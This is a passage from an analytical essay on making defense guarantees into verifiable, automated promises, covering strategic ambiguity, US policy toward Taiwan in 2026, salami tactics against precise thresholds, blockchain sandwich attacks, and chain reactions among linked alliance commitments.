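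A guarantor could still combine ambiguity with a verifiable promise. In Sass's theory, each player can credibly commit to an urn with a known degree of ambiguity, without looking inside it. A guarantor might commit to drawing from an urn of 100 balls and let others verify that between 20 and 50 of them are red, without learning the exact number. Cryptographers can already prove that a hidden number lies within a given range.

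The hidden number is hard to choose. If the guarantor chooses it, the adversary will reason that the guarantor would rather stay out of a war and has probably put in only 20 red balls. At a q of 0.2, the adversary gains by attacking. If a computer chooses the number at random, with each possibility equally likely, q is 0.35 on average and everyone can calculate it. The allies need a source of numbers that nobody can predict and that has no known odds. Computers are good at producing unpredictable numbers, but their usual methods have known odds.

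An outside arbiter with no stake in the war could choose the number, but others would try to guess the arbiter's habits. The odds would also become easier to estimate each time the urn was used. If it had produced help in 15 of 50 past crises, observers would have little doubt left about its contents. Serious wars are rare, so this might take a long time.

Greenberg's superpower needs ambiguity only because it can't see who broke the peace. If it had a trigger that identified the guilty country with probability *r*, each country would expect a payoff of 9(1 − *r*) from starting a war. Both would then prefer peace if *r* were at least 5/9, or about 56 percent, even if they maximized expected payoffs. The guarantor in the running example likewise needs a trigger only modestly better than no information. Ambiguity is therefore most valuable where staged or concealed provocations have made the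 evidence worthless.

### Secrets about strength

A guarantor can also be unpredictable because it hides what it has. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) modeled a large power that might attack a small one suspected of having weapons of mass destruction. The small power can spend money trying to acquire such weapons and can refuse inspections. Inspectors never make mistakes and cost almost nothing, so any harm from inspections comes from the information they reveal.

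The large power may be a dove, which doesn't want to attack; a hawk, which attacks whether or not the small power is armed; or an opportunist, which attacks if it discovers that the small power is unarmed. With full disclosure, an unarmed small power is exposed to opportunists, so it always tries to get weapons as long as they aren't too expensive. If it can keep everyone in doubt about whether it is armed, the doubt protects it, and it may not need to arm. Under those conditions, concealment reduces the spread of weapons.

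If weapons are costly enough, but still cheap enough that the small power would seek them under disclosure, every type of large power is better off without inspections. Even opportunists gain more from facing fewer armed countries than they lose from having less information. But concealment leads some opportunists to mistakenly attack an armed country, which inspections would have prevented. The small power may suffer enough from these attacks to prefer full disclosure.

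Baliga and Sjöström cite Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle in the years before the 2003 war that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. But he refused to remove all doubt, because he thought the truth would embolden his enemies. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and the suspected weapons were their main public justification.

The same logic applies to a guarantor that has to prove it has the forces it promised. Suppose it has one mobile brigade, which is free to help the protégé half the time and busy elsewhere otherwise. If nobody can see where the brigade is, the adversary puts q at 0.5 and expects to lose 10 by attacking, so it never attacks. If inspectors report the brigade's location, q is 1 while it is free and 0 while it is busy, so the adversary waits for a busy period and gains 40. With perfect inspection, the guarantor therefore deters an attack only half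 the time.

The guarantor could avoid this problem by proving less. It might bind itself to a secret random schedule and let inspectors confirm later that the brigade was free as often as promised. This is again a verifiable lottery, and it keeps the adversary from learning when to attack. But it works only if satellites and spies can't find the brigade.

### Deliberate gaps in a promise

Some ambiguity comes from what a contract leaves out. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston showed in 1998 that when a contract can't govern some of the parties' conduct, it is often best to leave other conduct unspecified too, even if a court could easily enforce terms on it. Each side can then use what was left unspecified to reward or punish the other for conduct that the contract can't govern.

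Suppose a guarantor can see whether its protégé trains its army seriously, but can't define serious training in terms code can check. Training lowers the protégé's payoff by 4, basic support raises it by 10, and full support raises it by 20. If the contract guarantees full support, the protégé gets 20 without training and 16 with it, so it doesn't train. If the guarantor is free to give full support only to a protégé that trains, the protégé gets 16 with training and 10 without it, so it trains.

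This works only if the guarantor would respond to good training with more help, perhaps because its own soldiers would be safer beside a competent ally. A guarantor that only wanted to save money could use the same freedom to give less, and the protégé would again fear abandonment. A sensible compromise would be to make basic support automatic and leave the rest to the guarantor's judgment. Better verification would reduce the need for this discretion, but only for conduct that someone can define precisely.

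Treaties seem to fit this pattern. Zhang (2026), in *Explaining Ambiguity in Alliance*, found that patrons that are less able to screen their clients and have worse information about them tend to make more ambiguous commitments. This is a correlation from a master's thesis, but it is consistent with Benson's argument that conditions are less useful when a guarantor can't observe its ally's conduct.

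A promise can also be ambiguous about the future. In Mei and Liu's model in *Deterrence Through Ambiguity*, deterrence is strongest when the defender has strong resolve now but is ambiguous about what it will do later. If the defender is also fully committed for the future, it can't deter an aggressor that is sufficiently determined to change the status quo. A small chance that its prospects will improve gives the aggressor a reason to wait.

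For example, suppose an aggressor expects to lose 10 by attacking now and 15 by accepting the status quo forever. Facing a permanent guarantee, it attacks. But if it sees a one-in-five chance of a later opportunity worth 20, then waiting is worth

0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 15 = −8,

which is better than −10, so it waits. The price is that the opportunity may actually arrive. A guarantor could create the same incentive with a promise that is binding for ten years and makes no commitment after that. Since the aggressor in this example calculates ordinary expected values, a lottery over renewal with known odds would work as well.

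### Taiwan in 2026

The best-known current example of deliberate ambiguity is US policy toward Taiwan. For decades the United States has armed the island without promising to fight for it, hoping both to deter a Chinese attack and to discourage Taiwan from declaring independence. Some presidents have been more explicit. According to the Global Taiwan Institute, George W. Bush said the United States had an obligation to defend Taiwan, and Joe Biden said four times that it would intervene.

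Trump has been more guarded. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Xi Jinping asked him directly whether the United States would defend Taiwan. Trump said he replied, "I don't talk about that," according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Refuses to Commit to Defending Taiwan*. He also expressed the fear of moral hazard when he said that he didn't want anyone to declare independence "because the United States is backing us," a remark quoted in Chatham House's *Trump's approach to Taiwan could jeopardize its future* (2026).

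Ambiguity can restrain both sides only if the adversary still thinks strong resistance is possible. FPRI's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) describes how Trump delayed a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan and called it a "good negotiating chip" with China. PBS News' *The best case scenario for Taiwan from the Trump-Xi summit* reports that the 2026 National Defense Strategy didn't mention Taiwan directly. In the running example, such signals might lower the range for q from 0.2–0.5 to 0.1–0.35. The protégé would be more frightened, but the adversary would expect to gain 5 even in its worst case. Chatham House similarly warns that Trump's comments could embolden Xi and make Taiwan's public doubt American protection.

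Those who want a clear American promise think ambiguity made sense when China was weaker. Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* argues that ambiguity now obscures American resolve when Beijing has both the ability and an incentive to use force. ChinaTalk's *Strategic Ambiguity vs Clarity* adds that China's military already plans for American involvement, and that Xi didn't respond to Biden's statements with a rash blockade or invasion.

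The planning point isn't clear evidence against ambiguity, because the theory predicts that an ambiguity-averse adversary will prepare for the worst. It is also weak evidence about q, since military planners prepare for many things they think unlikely. Biden's record better supports the case for clarity, although remarks in interviews and press conferences are a much weaker commitment than a treaty.

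Taiwan's behavior raises a more serious problem for the theory. An ambiguity-averse Taiwan should act as if it might have to fight alone, but War on the Rocks' *The Counter Intuitive Sensibility of Taiwan's New Defense Strategy* (2021) argues that Taiwan had designed its strategy to make American intervention as likely as possible, even though this would reduce how long its forces could survive a Chinese attack. The simple model assumes the protégé takes the range of q as given, but a real protégé can try to raise it, and has more reason to try the more it doubts its guarantor. On this account, a clearer promise would free Taiwan to prepare for a longer defense.

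IAI News' *US clarity with China is a dangerous mistake* argues that words alone would add little, because Washington would have to take material steps to make a promise believable, and that Washington has no chance of signing a mutual defense agreement with Taipei. A promise that software could check would address the credibility problem but not the political objections that rule out a treaty.

The Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan*, an account of a February 2026 debate among Harvard students, gives further arguments against a formal promise. Such a promise might reduce Taiwan's incentive to pay for its own defense and loosen the restraint on calls for independence. It might also lead Beijing to conclude that peaceful unification was no longer possible. Students on the other side answered that ambiguity makes it easier for the United States to back down, which weakens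 deterrence and worries its allies.

Some of this disagreement comes from treating clarity as an unconditional promise, but a clear promise could depend on Taiwan's conduct. The Strategist's *The false dichotomy between strategic clarity and dual deterrence on Taiwan* says that both camps wrongly assume that restraining both Beijing and Taipei requires ambiguity. A formal declaration of independence would be much easier to check than most provocations, because Taiwan would have to make it in public. The quieter steps that Beijing also calls provocative would be harder to define as conditions of the promise.

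Chance would play a part under either policy. Kristofer Seibt, a US Army strategist, applies Schelling's idea to Taiwan and thinks China might hold back because even a limited war could spread to Japan or become nuclear. But he calls this a "deeply unsatisfying" deterrent, since it depends on how China's leaders judge the risk, and they may be confident that they can control escalation or win quickly. A verifiable lottery would set the chance that the United States joined the war, but not the chance that the war then became nuclear.

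The Belfer Center account also raises the possibility of mixing the two policies. The United States would firmly promise to resist an invasion but remain ambiguous about blockades and lesser forms of pressure. Its commitment would be precise about the attack it most wants to prevent, while China would be unsure how much coercion it could get away with short of an invasion.

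## How a precise threshold can be exploited

A guarantor that firmly promises to resist an invasion has to define "invasion." An adversary that knows the definition can take a step that falls just short of it, wait for the guarantor to let it pass, and then take another. Strategists call this salami tactics. The phrase dates from the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi described getting rid of his rivals by "cutting them off like slices of salami" (*Salami Tactics*, 2021).

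### Small seizures instead of invasions

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling wrote that a child must have invented the tactic. A child told to stay out of the water sits on the bank with its feet in. It then stands up, reasoning that no more of it is wet than before, and starts to wade. Before long it is swimming, and its parents are only asking it to stay in sight.

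In *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) imagines the Soviet Union taking West Berlin this way during the Cold War, when Communist East Germany surrounded the city. The Soviets send military advisers to East Germany, and then tank brigades to train its forces. They stage clashes on the edge of West Berlin and send a division to keep things calm. Then they close the road into the city, and the East Germans offer to supply the city themselves. At every step, the Western allies have to ask whether this is an invasion, and the Soviets have an innocent explanation.

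Each slice is a fait accompli, a change that one side makes without the other's consent and that the other must then accept or try to reverse. To reverse it, the defender has to take the next step toward war, usually over something too small to be worth a war.

States that gain territory usually seize it by fait accompli. *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* in The National Interest quotes the political scientist Dan Altman's count of 112 such seizures from 1918 to 2016, compared with only 13 publicly declared threats that led another state to hand territory over. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) finds that before 1945 challengers often started a war and then tried to occupy large areas, while today they more often seize a small region and try to avoid war. They increasingly choose places with few people and no garrison.

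These counts don't separate victims with a guarantor from those without one, so they can't show how well defense commitments stand up to slicing. They also leave out threats made in private. But alliances do face the tactic. An article in War on the Rocks describes North Korea's small attacks as probes meant to wear down the alliance between the United States and South Korea without crossing its red lines.

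### Searching the code for gaps

An adversary can find a human guarantor's threshold only by creating real incidents, any of which might go wrong, and what it learns may be out of date by the next crisis. If the guarantor's promise is a program and the adversary has a copy, the adversary can secretly feed in imaginary attacks and see which ones trigger a response. For example, if the threshold lies between 0 and 40, the adversary can locate it to within 0.01 in 12 tests by testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time.

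In the running example, suppose the adversary's gain of 40 from an unopposed attack is the value of a province, and the promise activates at a loss of 5. Help is certain above that threshold, so an adversary that seized the whole province at once would face war and lose 60. But the search shows that taking a slice worth 4 draws no response. The adversary can therefore take the whole province in ten such slices without the guarantor ever breaking its promise.

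Verification makes this worse because the adversary can be sure that small slices are safe to take. If the adversary thought there was even a 10 percent chance of war over a slice worth 4, it would expect to lose 2.4 on each attempt.

A real program would have many conditions, such as casualties, weapons and location, and an adversary could use AI agents to search for combinations the allies never considered. Timing is one obvious gap. Schelling observed that a blockade does little harm on the first day and not much more on the second. If a blockade takes 0.1 from the protégé each day and the program checks each day's loss separately, the adversary can take the full 40 in 400 days.

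The guarantor could keep the threshold secret and prove only that it lies between 0 and 10. This protects the province only until the first probe. Suppose every value in that range is equally likely and the adversary takes a slice of 1. It runs a 10 percent risk of war, but if nothing happens, it knows that slices of 1 are safe and can take the other 39 at leisure. On average it gains

0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 60 = 30.

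### What happens to visible promises on blockchains

Public blockchains offer evidence that people will exploit visible automatic commitments. A trader who wants to exchange one cryptocurrency for another usually sends a signed order that commits them to trade on stated terms. The order waits in a public queue until a computer adds it to the ledger in a block with other transactions. Operators called searchers watch the queue, simulate how each order will affect prices, and pay to have their own trades placed around it.

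The profit from this is called maximal extractable value. *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), from the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, defines it as the most that a miner, validator or other agent can make by changing the order of transactions within a block.

*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes one such trade, from 10 May 2025. A trader had ordered 0.83 ether's worth of a coin called RATO. Just before the order went through, a searcher bought about 319 million RATO, which pushed up the price. The trader therefore received about 157 million RATO instead of 167 million, 6 percent less. The searcher immediately sold its coins at the higher price, for revenue of about $128.

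Traders call this a sandwich attack. Ethereum had more than 4,400 a day on average between October 2022 and September 2024. Estimates of the total profit vary widely with the period and the method. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the research, includes an older estimate of $18.41 million from front-running across 11 million blocks. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes the whole business as a "multibillion-dollar shadow economy."

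*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) says the same thing could happen to AI agents that make promises to one another. Whoever orders the transactions can simulate the other agents as often as it likes and then choose the best move against them. In program games, simulating a partner helps both sides cooperate. Here only one side can simulate the other before acting, and that side takes the gains. The paper also mentions incidents in which someone exploited lopsided payoffs in such commitments and caused a $20 million loss.

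The comparison with defense is limited because a government that misreads a guarantor's code may find itself at war, while a searcher whose trade fails loses very little. But the government also stands to gain much more than $128, and it could spend years studying one program. Some blockchain projects protect traders by hiding their orders until it is too late to exploit them. A guarantor can't simply do the same, because it wants the adversary to see the promise before deciding whether to attack.

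### Three repairs

Guarantors have traditionally dealt with slicing by stationing soldiers in the attacker's path. Slantchev compares the American troops in Cold War Europe to plate glass. The troops couldn't have stopped the Red Army, but the Soviets would have had to attack in strength to get past them, and nobody could have mistaken such an attack for a border incident. In the example, a garrison on each slice would raise the smallest possible attack above 5. Garrisoning every slice is expensive if there are ten, and impossible if the adversary can make them even smaller. The guarantor can change the program instead.

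**A cumulative trigger** adds up past losses and activates when the total reaches 5. The adversary can take one slice of 4, but a second would start a war. The allies must decide when old losses stop counting. If the total returns to zero every January, the adversary can take 4 a year and have the whole province in ten years. If it never resets, a trivial incident could start a war decades later because the total already stood at 4.9. If the allies compromise by shrinking the total by a tenth each year, the adversary could take almost 5 at once and almost 0.5 a year after that, so it would need about 70 years to take the rest.

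Somebody also has to decide what each slice was worth and who took it, and keep a running total. The allies could store the total on a blockchain, but this isn't entirely safe when a province depends on it. *SoK* describes time-bandit attacks, in which miners have an incentive to rewrite past blocks if they can capture more value than it costs to redo the work.

**A graded response** scales with the size of the attack. If the program imposes a penalty worth one and a half times whatever the adversary takes, a slice worth 4 brings a penalty of 6, and taking ten slices leaves the adversary 20 worse off. Seizing the whole province at once brings a penalty of 60, which in this example means war.

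Governments already do something like this in trade. Slantchev notes that many countries have procedures that automatically impose tariffs when another country subsidizes its exports. A military precedent dates from June 1945, when French troops occupied part of northern Italy that France wanted to annex and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman stopped issuing supplies to the French army until it withdrew, and Schelling reports that this worked. But the French depended completely on American supplies, and a guarantor rarely has such a convenient penalty to use against an adversary.

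An adversary that knows the penalty in advance can also calculate whether a slice is worth taking anyway. If the program assigns a slice a value of 4, but the slice contains a harbor worth 12 to the adversary, the adversary will take it, accept the penalty of 6 and still gain 6. It might also retaliate against the penalty, which could lead to the larger war that the graded response was meant to avoid.

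**A verifiable lottery** responds to every slice with a small chance of war. Schelling suggested the idea for guarantors that can't maintain reliable trip-wires everywhere. He wrote that "an occasional booby trap placed at random" might serve much the same purpose. In effect, the program draws a new secret threshold after each slice, so the adversary learns nothing from the slices that go unpunished.

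If the adversary takes a slice worth *s* and the guarantor fights with probability q, the adversary expects to gain *s*(1 − q) − 60q. This is zero when

q = *s*/(*s* + 60).

The probability is 6.25 percent for a slice of 4 and 40 percent for the whole province. Taking territory is not profitable at any size, so searching the code reveals no gap.

The price is a real risk of a major war over something small. An adversary that takes ten slices anyway sets off a war with probability

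1 − (60/64)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48.

This is higher than the 40 percent for taking everything at once, because in this calculation the adversary keeps the slices it took before the war. If war would also cost it those slices, the probability could fall from 1 in 16 for the first slice to 1 in 25 for the tenth, and the overall risk would again be exactly 40 percent.

| Promise | Adversary's expected result from trying ten slices of 4 | Chance of war if it tries all ten | Chance of war if it takes everything at once |
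|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 5 | Gains 40 | 0% | 100% |
| Cumulative trigger, never reset | Loses 56 | 100% | 100% |
| Graded response | Loses 20 | 0%, if it accepts the penalties | 100% |
| Verifiable lottery | 0 | 48% | 40% |

Whether the guarantor should accept the lottery depends on how often it deters the adversary. Earlier, the guarantor lost 20 by standing aside and 50 by fighting. If it loses 2 for each slice it gives up, it loses 20 by giving up all ten. With the lottery, it loses about 38 on average against an adversary that keeps slicing regardless. The binding device adds 1 to the guarantor's losses, so the lottery is worthwhile only if it stops the adversary at least half the time.

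Some adversaries may be hard to deter by relying on them to weigh the consequences. Altman's book *Taking Territory* draws on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of the book, reports that the motives were often image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers, and that miscalculated seizures have sparked many of the wars since 1945.

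Accidents are another problem for the lottery. Schelling pointed out that no country is likely to go to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. Suppose there are 50 innocent incidents at a border each year and the program scores each one as a loss of 0.1. Each has only about a 1 in 600 chance of starting a war, but together they have about an 8 percent chance of starting one each year. Ignoring losses below 0.5 would fix this, but it would give the adversary a new threshold to stay under. A better rule might be to count only land that the adversary still holds after a month, since soldiers who crossed by accident would have gone home by then. But that wouldn't help with raids or cyberattacks, which do damage without taking land.

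### Rules and standards

Lawmakers face a similar choice when they decide how precise to make a law. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analyzed it in 1992 as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. In Kaplow's analysis, lawmakers work out the details of a rule before anyone acts, while a court works out the details of a standard afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write, and standards take more work to apply and are harder to predict. A rule is usually worth the effort for conduct that happens often, because lawmakers do the work once and everyone uses the result.

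Attacks on allies are rare and seldom alike, which is an argument for using a standard, such as a promise to help after any serious attack, instead of detailed rules. AI weakens that argument by making it easier to write detailed rules for thousands of possible attacks. But an adversary can still use those rules to work out exactly which attacks would not trigger a response.

An adversary with a copy of an AI judge can find out how it would classify an attack before launching one. So even if the judge is meant to apply a standard, by deciding whether each incident was serious, it is a rule by Kaplow's test of timing, and probably one with gaps that its designers don't know about. To keep the advantages of a standard, the guarantor would have to leave the decision to people or to a model that the adversary can't run, and either choice makes the promise harder to verify.

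Those who prefer precise promises can reply that adversaries probe vague lines too. Schelling thought most commitments had a threshold below which they didn't operate, and that this threshold was usually unclear, which invites small tests. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, meaning islands lying awkwardly between two countries or places where the border was ambiguous. This supports drawing clear borders, but it is weaker evidence against vague promises, since a guarantor can be vague about whether it will defend a border that everyone agrees on.

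Leaving the decision to the guarantor's judgment doesn't prevent slicing either. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models one state repeatedly taking land from another, which each time can accept the loss or go to war. Land makes its owner stronger, and both sides know everything about each other. If slices can be any size and strength changes smoothly with land, the model's only equilibrium contains no war. The aggressor takes just enough each time to leave the victim indifferent between fighting and giving way. The weaker state shrinks to nothing or almost nothing if land adds a lot to military strength, but the slicing stops at a stable border if land adds little.

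Fearon's victim makes a sensible decision every time and may still end up with nothing. It would do better if it could bind itself in advance to fight over slices it would later prefer to concede, provided the aggressor believed it. Binding promises might therefore prevent salami tactics, even though such tactics can also exploit them. The promise in the example is so easy to exploit because it jumps from no response at 4 to certain war at 5, whereas the lottery is just as precise but has no such jump.

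### How the protégé can use the threshold

A protégé can read the guarantor's code as easily as an adversary can. If the promise activates at a loss of 5, a protégé that wants help against smaller attacks could put something valuable on exposed slices of territory. A radar station worth 2 on land worth 4 turns a minor seizure into a loss of 6, which brings the guarantor into the war. This might deter the seizure, but it also lets the protégé decide how much the guarantor has promised to defend. If the trigger is cumulative and losses stand at 4.9, a protégé that wants a war needs only to provoke or fake one more incident worth 0.1.

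The protégé can also misbehave just short of losing its cover. Suppose the promise depends on its conduct, and the program scores provocations and withdraws help at a score of 5. A protégé that wants to please its voters could keep to provocations that score 4, such as sending patrols into disputed waters. Say each one is worth 1 to its government if nothing happens, but carries a 5 percent chance that the adversary loses patience and attacks. As in the opening example, the protégé gains 20 from a war with help and loses 30 from a war alone. With help certain, each provocation is worth

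0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95.

Without the guarantor's help, each provocation would be worth −0.55 to the protégé, so it provokes only because the guarantor has promised to defend it. Ten such provocations have about a 40 percent chance of starting a war, and the guarantor's expected loss is 20.

In this example, reducing the protégé's cover a little for a small provocation, instead of withdrawing it all at the threshold of 5, would not remove the original dilemma. The chance of help would have to fall to 22 percent before the provocation stopped being worthwhile, and the adversary attacks if that chance is below 40 percent. Cover low enough to discourage even a provocation over a patrol boat would therefore invite an attack.

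A fine works better here, because it punishes the protégé but leaves the promise of help fully in force, so it doesn't encourage the adversary. The protégé could deposit money in a smart contract, which would deduct 2 for each provocation that scored 4. That is slightly more than the provocation is worth to the protégé. The fine would have to be larger for a more ambitious protégé. If a war with help were worth 70 instead of 20, each provocation would be worth 4.45. The guarantor would also need to check that the deposit could cover the next fine, since a protégé that had used it up could keep provoking without penalty.

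## Chain reactions among automatic promises

A guarantor usually has several allies, and those allies have allies of their own. A promise that works well between one guarantor and one protégé can become dangerous in such a network, because carrying it out may trigger other promises.

### How a war spreads

Political scientists call this danger chain-ganging, after prisoners who worked shackled together and could pull each other down. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder (not the Glenn Snyder who wrote about abandonment and entrapment) developed the idea in 1990, using the First World War as a leading example. When several great powers are evenly matched, losing a major ally would endanger any of them, so each follows its ally into war.

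Tierney (2011) argues in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* that this logic is flawed and that chain-ganging did not cause the outbreak of war in 1914. Christensen and Snyder replied in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* that they had never tried to explain why wars begin, only why European wars spread across the continent. Tierney also draws on research into how allies restrain each other. A guarantor can restrain an ally by threatening to stay out of a war, but if its help is automatic, it can make that threat only where its promise contains conditions.

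How far a war spreads depends mainly on k, the number of further promises that activate when a party enters the war, and p, the chance that a party keeps its promise. Each new party brings in kp others on average. If kp is below 1, each wave is smaller than the last, and the average number of parties at war, including the first, is 1/(1 − kp). If kp is above 1, the waves tend to grow.

| p, with k = 2 | kp | Average number of parties at war | Chance that the war keeps spreading |
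|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 5 | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 10 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | No limit | 56% |
| 1 | 2 | No limit | 100% |

The war usually stays small when p is 0.4, but when p is 1 it grows from one party to 3, 7, 15 and then 31, so a network of 20 has no neutrals left after the fourth wave. The calculation exaggerates the spread in a close-knit alliance, where many promises are to parties already fighting. It also assumes that parties decide independently, but in a real crisis they would probably watch each other.

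Broken promises have therefore helped keep conflicts from spreading, and better verification and binding would remove that limit. In the earlier verification example, better checks raised the chance of help from about 0.41 to about 0.81. If those estimates are accurate and k is 2, kp rises from 0.82 to 1.6. The protégé then has less reason to fear abandonment, but kp has passed 1, the threshold above which a chain reaction can keep growing through the network.

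### One false alarm among twenty

Automatic promises can also start a war that nobody chose. Suppose 20 parties agree that all of them will fight if any one party's trigger reports an attack, and each trigger has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year. If the errors are independent, the yearly chance of a general war is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

Over ten years the risk is about 87 percent, compared with just under 10 percent for a single guarantor with one such trigger.

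The shared risk would fall to 1 percent a year only if each trigger averaged no more than one false alarm in about 2,000 years. Testing could hardly establish a rate that low, since even a century without a false alarm from any of the 20 triggers would yield only 2,000 trigger-years of data. If the triggers all ran the same software, their errors would tend to coincide, so the yearly risk would be somewhere between 1 and 18 percent, but one trigger would also be a poor check on another.

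### Why a certain cascade might keep the peace

Linking promises may prevent war, because a cascade starts only after a first attack, and nobody may dare to attack if the cascade is certain. Suppose a strong adversary values a province at 150 and loses 60 for each defender it fights. It gains 90 against one defender and 30 against two, but loses 30 against three. A network that reliably brings in the third defender therefore prevents a war that the first two could not.

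An uncertain chain reaction can be worse than either a certain one or none. An adversary may attack in the hope that one of the promises will fail, and if they all hold, the result is a large war that the promises did not deter. In 1914, Germany could hope that Britain would stay out because Grey's warning came late in the crisis. An adversary that could check every promise beforehand would be much less likely to make that mistake.

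Benson found that some conditional alliances were associated with fewer conflicts, which offers some support for the deterrence argument. But *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* concludes that an agreement's effects depend partly on its specific content, so the record of ordinary treaties may be weak evidence about a network of automatic ones.

Whether linking is wise depends on how many attacks it would deter, compared with how many false alarms, accidents and undeterrable attacks it would enlarge. Suppose a local war has a total cost of 100 and a general war 1,000. Let d be the number of attacks a year that linking would prevent, f the number of wars begun by error, and u the number of attacks that nothing would deter. Linking saves 100 for each prevented attack and adds 900 to each of the other wars, so it is worthwhile only if

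100d > 900(f + u), or d > 9(f + u).

If u is 0.01 and f is 0.18, as in the network of 20, linking would have to prevent about 1.7 attacks a year. With much better triggers and an f of 0.01, it would have to prevent one every five or six years, which is at least conceivable for 20 parties in a dangerous region. But d is hard to estimate, because there is no record of the wars that deterrence prevented.

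### Promises that contradict each other

In a network, the promises may allow several outcomes, or none. *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, by Bastianello and Ismail (2021), illustrates this with two people planning a vacation. If each says "I go if you go, and not otherwise," they could both go or both stay home. If one says this but the other promises to go if the first stays home, and not otherwise, no plan keeps both promises.

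Suppose A promises to fight if B fights, but B promises to fight unless A is already fighting. If A and B are allies, B's exception might be a sensible attempt to save effort.

| Outcome | Each fights if the other does | A fights if B does; B fights unless A does | Each fights unless the other does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fight | Consistent | B breaks its promise | Both break their promises |
| Only A fights | Both break their promises | A breaks its promise | Consistent |
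| Only B fights | Both break their promises | A breaks its promise | Consistent |
| Neither fights | Consistent | B breaks its promise | Both break their promises |

A computer told to carry out the contradictory pair would still act, but its actions would repeat in a four-day cycle if each party responds to what the other did the day before and neither is fighting at first. B fights alone on the first day, both fight on the second, A fights alone on the third, and neither fights on the fourth.

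With three parties the contradiction is harder to see, because each ally could read its own promise and its partner's and find nothing wrong. Suppose A promises to fight if B fights, B promises to fight if C fights, and C promises to fight unless A fights. If A fights, C stays out, so B stays out, so A must stay out too. If A stays out, C fights, so B fights, so A must fight. In any single loop like this, an odd number of "unless" clauses leaves no consistent outcome, while an even number, including zero, leaves two.

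The parties need a rule for promises that fail to settle on one outcome. Bastianello and Ismail mostly assume that everyone then gets the worst payoff in the game, unless one of the consistent outcomes is best for everybody. They show that with four or more players, this rule can sustain any outcome, because a player who changes its promise may bring on the worst payoff. An alliance that treated contradictory promises as a reason for general war could therefore lock its members into a very bad arrangement.

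A safer rule, available when the promises contain no exceptions, starts with just the parties under attack and adds an ally only when its promise requires it to fight. The process stops at the smallest war consistent with everyone's promises. Two allies who have each promised "I fight if you fight" stay at peace until something else brings one of them in.

### The same problem among banks

Banks have already built large networks of conditional promises. In a credit default swap, one firm promises to pay another if a third defaults on its debts. *Default Ambiguity* (Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston, 2020) examines whether an authority that could see every contract could always work out which banks were bankrupt. It can when the contracts are ordinary loans, and one of the solutions is best for every bank, but with swaps there may be no solution, or several that favor different banks.

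One of their examples has no solution. Bank X owes a creditor 1, and Bank Y owes X 2. X has no other assets, and Y's only asset is a large swap on X that Bank Z sold it.

- If X doesn't default, Z pays nothing, so Y can't pay X, and X defaults.
- If X defaults, Z pays Y enough to cover its debt to X, so X can pay its creditor and doesn't default.

X is in effect insured against its own default, so the default would cancel itself. This can happen without anyone having acted foolishly. Y might have borrowed from X and later bet against it, before some shock wiped out both banks' other assets.

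Settling the contracts one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the order. In a version of the example where bankruptcy destroys half of a bank's incoming payments, if the authority starts with X's debt, X ends up with 2 and Y with 4. If it starts with Y's, X gets nothing and Y gets 6. In another example, two banks are insured against each other's default and exactly one of them must fail. Each would lobby for the other to be declared bankrupt. Similarly, two guarantors who each promise to fight unless the other does would argue about which of them has to fight.

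The contradiction depends on bankruptcy destroying value, which makes payments drop abruptly when a bank falls just short of what it owes. Schuldenzucker and colleagues prove that without this drop a solution always exists, because banks can pay part of their debts. Defense promises could also allow partial fulfillment. If A commits the same share of its forces as B, and B commits whatever share A leaves uncovered, each sends half. Graded responses therefore have a use beyond stopping salami tactics, although half of each country's forces might not be enough to deter an attacker.

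Restricting the network also helps. Schuldenzucker and colleagues draw an arrow for every way one bank's health affects another's, and mark the arrows where one bank gains from another's trouble. A network with no loops of arrows has exactly one solution. Mutual defense is a loop, so allies could hardly ban all loops. But a solution also exists if no loop contains a marked arrow. For an alliance, the closest equivalent is to forbid "unless" clauses inside loops.

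The arrows have to include the events a promise depends on, as well as the parties who made it. In the bank examples, a chart of who might owe money to whom has no loops, so it would look safe. A map of who has promised to defend whom could be misleading for the same reason. Sending all contracts through one well-funded central institution doesn't guarantee a solution, because the banks' finances still depend on each other. An alliance headquarters that held everyone's promises would have the same weakness.

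Checking an unrestricted network may also be impractical. Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston (2017) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps* that deciding whether a swap network has a solution is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large network. Papp and Wattenhofer (2020), in a paper also called *Default Ambiguity*, show that even getting close to the best of several solutions is hard in the same sense.

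Chain reactions shouldn't worry a small alliance much. If twenty parties can each either fight or stay out, there are about a million possible outcomes, and a laptop could check them all in moments. A hundred AI agents with the same choice have about 10³⁰ possible outcomes, which is too many to check, so a large market in automatic promises would need rules that keep the network simple.

### What readable programs do to each other

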